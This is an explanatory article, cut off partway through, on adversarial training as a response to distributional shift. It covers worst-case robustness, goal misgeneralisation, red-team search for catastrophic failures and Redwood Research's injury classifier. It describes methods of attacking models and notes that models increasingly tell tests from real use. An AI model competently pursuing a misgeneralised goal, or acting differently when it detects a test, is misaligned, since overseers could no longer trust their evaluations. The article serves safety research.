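# Adversarial training as a response to distributional shift in learned systems

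## What distributional shift is and why average performance can mislead

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning system behave well in situations that are rare or absent in its ordinary training examples. A person or a program searches for inputs on which the system behaves badly, and the developers then train the system on those inputs. The method addresses distributional shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training and those in which it is used. Because of how such systems learn, a system can do very well in training and badly afterwards.

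### Learning from an average

Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes an input (a photograph, a sentence, the state of a game) and returns an output (a label, a reply, a move). To train one, developers collect examples that pair an input x with the right output y, and they choose a loss function L, which scores how far the network's output lies from the right one. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field, write the quantity that training lowers as

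E(w) = (1/l) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w))

where w stands for the parameters, f(xᵢ, w) for the network's output on example i, and l for the number of examples. This is simply the average loss. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps: the computer works out how a slight change in each parameter would raise or lower the average loss, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats, usually with a small batch of examples at a time. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts and receives rewards, average reward takes the place of average loss and training raises it.

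The training distribution is the range of situations from which the training examples come, together with how often each situation occurs. Developers want a low loss when the system is in use. Training on a sample achieves this if the sample resembles the situations of use closely enough, but developers cannot check this assumption about the world through any amount of training.

A classifier's average error depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose a classifier errs on 0.1% of ordinary inputs and on half of some unusual kind, and the unusual kind makes up one training example in a thousand. Its average error is about 0.15%, which most developers would be happy with. If the unusual kind later makes up a fifth of all inputs, the same classifier errs about 10% of the time. Gradient descent does little to fix this weakness beforehand, because the unusual inputs add only 0.05 percentage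 points to the average error, and inputs that never occur in training add nothing.

A network can also reach a low loss by relying on a pattern that holds only in the training distribution. Ji and colleagues mention photographs in which green grass is a strong predictor of the label "cow". If nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass, a network that detects grass scores almost as well as one that detects cows. A photograph of a cow on a beach would distinguish the two networks, but more photographs of cows in meadows would not. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of the parameters can perform equally well on the training data and differ elsewhere. Which setting training produces depends on the network's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random initial values of its parameters.

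### What can shift, and how much it matters

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, expresses distributional shift for a classifier as P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y), meaning that the joint probability of inputs and correct answers differs between training and use. This can happen because new kinds of input appear, because the old kinds arrive in a different mix, or because the correct answers change even though the inputs look the same. A system that takes actions can also cause shift itself, since its behaviour affects which situations it meets next.

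A change of mix is the mildest of these, but it can still do a lot of damage. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies classifiers that answer when they are confident enough and otherwise abstain. In one test case, requests outside a virtual assistant's scope made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool. When they rose to 30% of the traffic, accuracy on the requests the system answered fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the data to match the new mix exactly brought that accuracy back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. A change in the right answers was harder to repair, because comparing old inputs with new ones provides no information for correcting it. At 10% severity, the recalibrated system abstained on everything.

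Other shifts are harmless. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour-classifying model at two new sites. The images at both differed greatly from those at the original site, yet accuracy dropped substantially at only one. A different scanner or stain changes how an image looks without necessarily changing the features the model relies on, so the size of a shift is a poor guide to its danger. A shift confined to rare but consequential cases may matter a great deal even if the overall score holds steady. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) concludes that the conditions of a test are part of the claim it supports. If a self-driving car has done well in certain weather on certain roads, we need further evidence to conclude that it will do well in other weather and on other roads.

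All the scores so far measure average-case performance, weighting each situation by how often it comes up. Worst-case performance is how a system does on the input it handles worst, however rare that input is. This measure appeals to anyone worried about shift, because changing how often each input comes up cannot make the worst case worse as long as the possible inputs and their right answers stay the same.

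The two measures can differ greatly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an experiment with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. Researchers trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation that went into KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of the time.

### Incompetence, attack and the wrong goal

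Shah and colleagues describe an agent that fails in two different ways. It moves through a simulated landscape and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for a correct sphere and loses reward for a wrong one. During training, an expert partner walked the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. One of the failures was incompetence on an unfamiliar input. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

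The researchers also left the agent's view unchanged and replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, steering round obstacles as well as before, and kept collecting penalties even though it could observe its past rewards. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Another example is the game agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which often ran past a relocated coin to the end of the level. "Goal" here does not imply desires. Shah and colleagues require only that the system's behaviour amounts to doing some other task well, and that the system has the abilities the intended task requires.

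Attackers can also cause errors. Researchers have made an image classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, an attack that NIST (2025), the American standards agency, includes in its catalogue. An input constructed to make a system fail is called an adversarial example.

In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed dividing failures into benign and malign. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly in a situation it cannot handle, and the result may be erratic or may serve an outside attacker. The agent with the inverted view and the classifier with the stickered sign are both examples. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but serves an unintended goal, as the agent did when it followed the wrong partner.

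Benign failures can still do harm. A misread stop sign can kill someone, and Christiano grants that incompetence in a high-stakes setting could be catastrophic, as human incompetence could. He singles out malign failures because they push consistently towards whatever the system is pursuing and away from what people want. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal can also do worse than an incompetent one. In the experiment with the spheres, an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the agent that skilfully followed the wrong partner ended far below zero.

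The distinction changes what developers have to prevent. They probably can't guarantee that a system never errs on any input, and Christiano thinks they don't need to. He has some hope of the narrower guarantee that a system never uses its abilities for the wrong end. Better general skills cure incompetence, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that they can worsen goal misgeneralisation. If a system plans with a biased measure of success, a more accurate model of how the world works helps it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

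Christiano acknowledges that ordinary mistakes can be hard to separate from competent pursuit of the wrong goal. For example, a system might guess what a person wants and then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the guess. A slightly wrong guess is an ordinary mistake, but the search will then apply the system's full ability to an outcome the person does not want.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides language models' errors into bias, where a model repeats the same wrong result, and variance, where its wrong results scatter, generally using at least 30 samples per question. Variance made up a larger share of the errors when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and, by a noisier trend, less consistent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures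 to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a model can repeat a wrong answer to an exam question without pursuing any goal, so bias is an imperfect measure of goal-directed failure. An average over a set of questions would also not reveal a competent, harmful behaviour that only a rare input triggers.

### Rare failures when nothing shifts

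Ordinary testing has trouble with rare failures even if the situations never change. Suppose a system has a fixed but unknown probability q of failing badly on each use, and testers see no failure in n trials. How likely is at least one failure in the next m uses?

The answer requires some opinion about q before the tests. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given q, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, so a clean record shifts belief towards small values; after rescaling so that the total probability is 1, the density of belief over q is (n + 1)(1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of m more clean uses is (1 − q)ᵐ. Averaging it over that density gives (n + 1)/(m + n + 1), and the chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

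P(at least one failure in m uses) = m/(m + n + 1)

With a million clean trials behind the system, the results are these:

| Later uses (m) | m/(m + n + 1), with n = 1,000,000 | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000/1,010,001 | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000/2,000,001 | about 50% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000/1,001,000,001 | about 99.9% |

A clean record therefore gives real assurance only for a number of uses much smaller than the number of trials.

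The three figures depend on the choice of prior. Jeffreys's prior, a common alternative with more weight at the extremes, lowers them to roughly 0.5%, 29% and 97%, which doesn't change the conclusion. A tester who began with even odds that the system cannot fail at all, and a uniform prior otherwise, would put the chance that it can fail at about one in a million after a million clean trials. But that prior assumes most of what the tests were supposed to establish, and nothing in the training of a neural network justifies it.

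Real tests usually have far fewer than a million trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. After a thousand clean trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next billion uses is above 99.99%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) also observes that even rare worst-case behaviours will occur at that volume. Most products can tolerate one bad output in a billion, but the calculation matters where a single failure would be catastrophic.

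Testers can use a small sample to forecast risk at a larger scale, not just to count failures. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each query will produce the bad behaviour, which may be small but above zero even when almost every reply is safe. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so they can extrapolate the trend to larger numbers of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

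Both the formula and the forecasts assume that tests and later uses are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution and no draw affects another. A distributional shift breaks this assumption. The failure rate in use can then differ from the rate in the tests, so even a million clean trials set no limit on it. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the main reason to care about failures rarer than one in a billion is that a shift can make them much more likely. The assumption also breaks if the system looks for signs of testing, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models have more commonly been able to tell tests from real use.

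### Looking for failures on purpose

Random testing finds failures only as often as they occur. An adversary is a person, program or model that searches for inputs or environments on which the system behaves badly. It can concentrate on cases where failure is likely. Adversarial training makes this search part of training. The adversary finds inputs on which the current system fails, the developers pair them with the correct outputs, and gradient descent trains the system on these examples, often alongside ordinary ones. The adversary then searches for failures in the updated system, which may have different weaknesses.

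Adversarial training works by changing the average that gradient descent lowers. In the invented example above, the unusual inputs added 0.05 percentage points to the average error. If the adversary finds enough of them to make up half of the training examples, they add 25 points, and training can hardly lower the average without reducing the error on them. Similarly, if the adversary keeps finding images of cows on beaches, a model that recognizes cows by detecting grass will have a high training error.

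NIST similarly defines adversarial training for classifiers as adding adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels and generating new ones as training proceeds. Training against stronger attacks makes a model more resilient, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat and takes considerable computation. For language models, Bengio and colleagues describe adversarial training as teaching a model to refuse to cause harm, even in unfamiliar contexts, and to resist users who try to trick it. They consider it effective against misuse but still imperfect. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises the concern that once catastrophic behaviour becomes extremely rare, a red team (the people or models that look for failures before release) may be unable to search enough inputs to find even one example.

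## Training on the worst input within a defined set

Finding failures is easier when the adversary starts from an ordinary input and may change it only within stated limits, which researchers call the threat model. They have studied this search most closely in image classification, where the adversary may make each pixel slightly lighter or darker. Failures are easy to recognise there because the altered photograph usually looks the same to a person and should get the same label.

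### The objective and one step of training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of such training as a min-max problem. In the symbols used earlier for the average loss, it is

min_w E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(y, f(x + δ, w)) ]

As before, x is an input (here the list of an image's pixel values), y its correct label, w the network's parameters and L the loss. E is the average over examples from the training distribution D. The adversary's change to the image is δ, with one number per pixel, and S is the set of changes that the threat model permits. The network's output for the altered image is f(x + δ, w). For each example, the adversary picks the permitted change that maximizes the loss, and the developers pick the parameters that minimize the average of those worst losses.

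The objective is still an average over examples. It takes the worst case only among the permitted changes to each example, so a rare kind of input gets as little weight as it does in standard training.

For images, the most common choice of S is the ℓ∞ threat model, which lets each pixel change by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. An ℓ2 threat model instead limits the square root of the summed squares of the changes, so the adversary can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. If the worst loss within S is low enough for an image, no permitted change can make the network misclassify it, but the network may still fail on changes outside S, such as a rotation.

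Nobody can check every permitted change, so the adversary approximates the worst one by projected gradient ascent. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8. Take a photograph labelled "horse". The computer first shifts each pixel by a random amount within the limit. It then works out, for every pixel, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the pixel 2 units in the direction that raises it. If a pixel has strayed more than 8 units from its original value, the computer returns it to the limit; this is the projection. In symbols, each step is

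xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

where α is the step size, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Π is the projection. A pixel that started at its original value and moved the same way seven times would travel 14 units, but the projection holds it at 8.

After the seventh step, the computer feeds the altered image to the network, still labeled "horse", and ordinary gradient descent adjusts the parameters w to lower the loss on that image. For the next batch of images, the computer finds new alterations using the updated network.

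This last step treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst change depends on w. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the adversary has found a true maximum, but neither condition quite holds for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, it ended at similar losses each time. This is fair evidence that gradient-based searches rarely miss a much worse change, though it cannot rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss.

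### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain the effect of such tiny changes. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant b. It chooses one class if this score, w·x + b, is positive and the other if it is negative.

Suppose the image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the adversary may change each pixel by 0.1. To lower the score, it darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but together the 784 changes lower it by 7.84. An image that the classifier got right with a score of 3 now scores −4.84 and is misclassified.

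Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down by 0.1, the score would typically move by about 0.28, and a tester using random noise would almost never see the failure. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar contrast in a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s, which erred on 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of attacked ones when each pixel could change by up to 0.25.

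For a linear classifier the adversary's problem has an exact solution, which shows what robust training rewards. Let y be 1 or −1 for the two classes. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is right, and the worst permitted change reduces it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With the usual logistic loss, the robust objective becomes the average of

log( 1 + exp( −[ y(w·x + b) − ε Σ|wᵢ| ] ) )

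In the example, Σ|wᵢ| is 78.4, and the attack raises the loss on the image from about 0.05 to 4.85. A classifier that gave the same image a score of 3 using only 40 pixels, each with a weight of size 0.5, would have Σ|wᵢ| of 20. The adversary could lower its score only from 3 to 1, which would not change the classification. Training on the worst case therefore favours classifiers that rely on a few strong signals over those that rely on hundreds of faint ones.

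L1 weight decay, a common technique, also penalises the sum of absolute weights, but it adds the penalty to the loss, so the penalty remains however large the classifier's margin becomes. The robust objective subtracts the penalty from the margin, so its effect shrinks once the margin is large enough.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) count against this. The straight line from an ordinary image to its adversarial version crossed many of the network's linear pieces, more than a line in a random direction did. The example is exact for linear classifiers but only a partial guide to deep networks.

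Another explanation, which the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* attributes to Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice and small changes can erase. As evidence, they trained a network only on adversarially altered images whose labels looked wrong to people, and it still did well on ordinary photographs. The grass behind the cows is a similar pattern, except that people can see it.

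### From the first attacks to the current records

Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported the problem in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They suggested that adversarial inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to nearly every test image. Their method for finding these inputs was too slow for routine training. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. On handwritten digits, training on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked images cut a network's error under this attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error above 86%.

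Mądry and colleagues then trained networks against attacks computed in many steps. Their network for handwritten digits classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, their network classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. They also found that robustness requires larger networks. Very small networks trained against the strong attack gave every image the same label.

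RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In April 2026 its CIFAR-10 record was still 73.71%, set by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. With the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. On ImageNet, a larger collection of more detailed photographs, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) beat the previous record by 11.4 points in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* after training on billions of images from the web.

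| Classifier | Change allowed per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% | original images |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images added |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), best on RobustBench | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 50 million synthetic images added |
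| ImageNet, Wang and colleagues | 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | over 5 billion training samples |

Scaling up current methods of adversarial training would improve robustness only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on synthetic data of varying amount and quality, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, which is roughly their estimate of human performance on the same attacked images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. This estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, so its details deserve little trust, but it is a good reason to look for better algorithms.

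### Weak attacks and false confidence

A measured robust accuracy is the share of images on which a particular attack failed. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that this makes it an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack may succeed where the known ones failed. The bound has often been loose. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that the reported robustness of most was over ten percentage points too high. A later attack outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

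On the current leaderboard, MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be the CIFAR-10 record, but an attack adapted to it lowers this to 73.10%. Another defence there fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

Researchers usually respond by attacking each defence with several methods, including some designed for it, and by letting outsiders try. Mądry and colleagues published their networks as a challenge so that outsiders could attack them. Such tests make the reported figures more believable but don't prove them. Proofs are possible, but networks that have them have been less accurate. One network on RobustBench has a mathematical guarantee for 32.24% of test images, but it classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

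A weak attack does more damage when developers train on it. The network can learn to handle the particular changes the attack produces but remain vulnerable to others that are equally small. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained on one-step attacks with a limit of 12/255 scored 0.00% under AutoAttack, but its 80.23% accuracy on ordinary images gave no sign of the collapse. The same method worked well with a limit of 2/255, probably because the loss is close to linear over such short distances, so one step finds nearly the worst point.

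Multi-step attacks largely avoid the collapse but need more computation. Adding random noise before the single step takes less, and it brought robust accuracy at 12/255 back to 30.17%. *SORA* (2026) warns that many of these fast methods require a lot of hidden tuning to keep training stable.

Adversarial training of language models also depends on a strong adversary. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adversarially trained spam classifiers built from language models of several sizes, aiming to reduce an attack's success rate to 10%. All 16 runs reached that target when the training examples came from a strong, gradient-guided search, but no model of any size reached it when the examples came from an attack that used random tokens (words or pieces of words).

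### The cost in accuracy and the limits of computation

Papers on robustness seldom make clear how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the robust models' average loss in accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points on the easiest of four benchmarks to 17.5 on the hardest. About half of these comparisons used a similar design rather than the same one. Without them, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

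Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs partly because the task is harder. A simple line may separate two sets of points, but a boundary that also keeps a small box around every point on the correct side may have to bend a great deal, and the network needs the capacity to represent it. The network also learns to ignore patterns that predict the label but that an adversary can erase, which makes it safer under attack but somewhat less accurate otherwise.

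The trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy is not fixed. Larger networks and far more data helped raise both on CIFAR-10 between the 2017 and 2024 results. In the early experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. But the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost six points higher than the classifier with the record robust accuracy.

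Theorists have asked whether some robust classifiers are too hard to find. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues constructed tasks on which an efficient robust classifier exists and an ordinary one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one is computationally infeasible if factoring large numbers is hard. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan extended this result to larger changes to the input in *Computational limitations in robust classification and win-win results* (2019). They also constructed tasks on which robust classification is possible only for a classifier with unlimited computing power.

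These results show that no training method can succeed on every task. The hard tasks have cryptographic problems built into them, so the results don't tell us whether an ordinary task like recognising horses is also hard. Degwekar and colleagues prove a partial converse, that any task that is hard in this way yields a cryptographic tool, such as a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. They call this a win-win because we get either a robust classifier or new cryptography, though the cryptography is little help to someone who needs the classifier.

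### Adversaries that change the whole distribution

Small changes to each input do not cover a change in the mix of situations. Distributionally robust optimisation can, because it lets the adversary choose the distribution:

min_w max_Q∈U E_(x,y)∼Q [ L(y, f(x, w)) ]

Q is a candidate distribution, and U is a set of distributions close, in some stated sense, to the training distribution.

In one version, the adversary may only reweight the existing examples. The invented classifier described earlier has an average error rate that rises from about 0.15% to about 10% when an unusual kind of input grows to a fifth of the total. If U permits that mix, the objective takes the higher rate into account, and reducing errors on the unusual inputs can lower it substantially. Slight pixel changes would not have this effect because they leave the mix of inputs unchanged.

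In another version the adversary may move examples as well, and U limits how far they move on average. With an average limit of ε, the adversary can leave 99 of 100 examples unchanged and move the other by 100ε. If the limit applies to each example separately, the problem is the same as Mądry and colleagues', so their objective is a special case.

In reweighting, the adversary cannot put weight on a situation that never occurs in the data. It also tends to emphasise mislabelled examples, since those have a high loss. A large network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any of them, so changing their weights has little effect on training, even if the network does badly on new examples of the rare kind. Developers also have to choose U, just as they had to choose S. A set that is too narrow omits the shift that actually happens, while one that is too broad trains the network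 for absurd mixtures and makes it worse on likely ones.

### Who sets the limits and the labels

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* revisits a 2018 exchange about how far adversarial training can go in principle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted that gradient descent would leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, meaning inputs that look typical of the training data but don't get the intended label. He did not think any feasible amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano replied that classifying every slightly altered image correctly probably just takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

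The essay tentatively supports Christiano's view, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues. They attacked adversarially trained classifiers by changing images by up to 30 units of ℓ2 distance; two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The changes that fooled the classifiers also changed what people saw, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The robust networks apparently relied on some of the same features as people.

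Later evidence is less encouraging. Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, these images, many of which look like noise to people, vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of the class. More robust networks had smaller sets, but even the best of them assigned vastly more images to the class than a person would. The min-max objective does not directly train networks to reject such images, because they are not small alterations of any photograph.

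In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be one half because exactly one of each pair could agree with a given person. A single classifier could still have done much better than the rest, but none did. A fairer comparison comes from 17 robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

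On present evidence, Christiano's prediction holds up moderately well for tiny changes to small photographs, leaving aside the drawbacks of adversarial training. Yudkowsky's concern covers any input that a capable search could find, and adversarial training has not removed the squiggles across that wider set.

A commenter on the essay objected that adversarial training needs a model of what the adversary may do and correct labels for whatever the adversary produces. More computing power would not resolve this objection. For images, Goodfellow and colleagues described the standard shortcut, which replaces the human labeller with a rule that "copies labels from nearby points", so an altered image of a horse is still labelled a horse.

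Even within 8/255, an attack sometimes changes an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They judged 727 invalid because the picture no longer showed the labelled object clearly or now seemed to show something else. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Wider limits make the problem worse. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary that may change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any image a uniform grey, leaving no correct label.

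The commenter had in mind a system that judges whether an action or outcome is good, while a far more capable AI searches for whatever scores highest. It is hard to say what such an adversary could not do, and a small change to a plan can turn a good outcome into a terrible one, so giving a plan the same label as a similar one would be unsafe. Developers could ask people to judge each new case, but that is slow and expensive when training needs millions of examples. People's judgements may also have adversarial examples. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues is some evidence that they do, since changes much smaller than the usual difference between two photographs altered what the participants saw.

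## Searching for rare catastrophic failures

An adversary limited to small changes to photographs will miss failures that start from entirely different inputs. Some of those failures are so bad that even one is unacceptable, such as Christiano's example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In 2016 he described a way to train systems to avoid such events, in which the adversary may use any situation it can produce and looks only for catastrophes, not ordinary mistakes.

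### Learning with catastrophes

In Christiano's model, an agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of everything the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, developers also have an oracle that can decide whether any given transcript is catastrophic. For a fairly weak system, the oracle could be a person. The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so developers can look for catastrophes before the agent acts in the world. Once the agent is in use, nobody has time to consult the oracle before each action, and a single catastrophe counts as total failure.

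The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have coped with them. Christiano also assumes that some way of behaving never leads to catastrophe in any environment. A commenter pointed out that this assumption fails if the oracle judges only outcomes, since some possible environment will produce the terrible outcome however the agent acts. For example, a falling bridge can crush a car that was being driven well. The oracle therefore has to judge decisions, which is harder than recognizing a terrible outcome.

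With unlimited computing power, developers could run the agent in every possible environment, add any catastrophic transcript to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until no catastrophes remained. Christiano argues that a competent learner would need only a limited number of these corrections. But the search is infeasible, because even if an episode consisted of just 100 observations with two possible values each, there would be about 10³⁰ sequences to try. At a billion sequences a second, that would take some 40 trillion years.

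He therefore replaces the exhaustive search with a second learning system, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment. Before each real episode, training goes as follows:

1. The adversary supplies an observation, the agent responds, and they alternate until the transcript is complete.
2. The oracle judges the transcript.
3. If it is catastrophic, the agent trains on it with a reward of −1 and the adversary with a reward of +1. The count of safe games goes back to zero, and they play again.
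4. If it is safe, the adversary trains on it with a reward of −1, and they play again.
5. After a set number of safe games in a row, the agent moves on to a real episode.

The adversary acts as a red team, and the failures it finds become training data. It has to be better at triggering failures than the real environment is, but it doesn't have to find every one. Christiano hopes that if the adversary can't produce a catastrophe, the real environment can't either.

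The loop also needs an oracle that can recognise catastrophic actions. A powerful system might take one that looks harmless to a person. In that case, Christiano would want the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained. Building such an oracle is a separate problem, and the rest of the argument depends on a solution to it.

### How quickly the search runs out

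Christiano did not expect this loop to work on its own. In 2018 he illustrated the main difficulty by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The tenth would then take about 17 minutes, the twentieth 12 days and the fortieth nearly 35,000 years.

A year has about 31.5 million seconds. If the adversary finds one kind of failure after another, the first 23 take 16.8 million seconds. The 24th needs another 16.8 million, but only about 14.7 million remain in the year. Searching a thousand times as long raises the total only to 33, because each doubling of the search time adds one kind of failure.

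Deployment can easily involve far more experience than that, since a million copies of a system running for a year accumulate a million years of it. If failures turned up in deployment at the same rate as in the adversary's search, the 43rd kind would appear, 20 beyond what a year of searching had found. A dedicated adversary should find failures much faster than chance, but Christiano argues that the world is also many times more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce situations that the adversary cannot.

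The doubling is an illustration, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If finding the Nth kind of failure took N² seconds instead, a year of searching would find 455 kinds, and a thousand times as much searching would find about 4,555. Training on one failure may also fix others with the same cause, including some the adversary never found. Nobody knows how search time actually grows for any system of interest. But the first failures discovered are generally the easiest to find, so a high early rate of discovery is weak evidence about what remains.

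Christiano proposes ways to make each failure easier to find, because searching for longer helps so little. Tools that reveal a network's internal workings could show the adversary where to look. They could also let the adversary succeed merely by getting the system to reason in a way that would lead to catastrophe under other conditions. Another option is to let the adversary change some of the network's internal computation directly. These changes need strict limits, because an adversary with complete control of the internals could make any system misbehave, even one that is safe on every real input.

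Developers could also make the system's observations easier for the adversary to fake, for example by replacing live video of a scene with a short written description. Methods for proving that a network has no bad inputs could guide the search, and the adversary could use AI assistants. Developers could relax the task further by letting the adversary submit a pseudo-input, a description of a class of inputs, when it cannot construct a specific input.

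### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, tried the basic loop on a language task in a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce a physical injury to any character. An injury stood in for a catastrophe, and the researchers hoped to build a system that never produced one.

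The system's generator, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters fine-tuned on fan fiction, proposed sentences. The classifier, a model with 304 million parameters, estimated the probability that each sentence was injurious. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another. Redwood trained only the classifier adversarially, with human contractors as the oracle. The fan fiction was a narrow sample. In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the lead researcher said a sorting mistake had left the generator's training data dominated by stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy.

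The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each a prompt with its continuation. Redwood then attacked it in three ways, training a new classifier after each:

- **Unaided people.** Contractors wrote snippets in a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they thought it injurious and the classifier put the probability of injury below 5%. This added 1,492 training examples.
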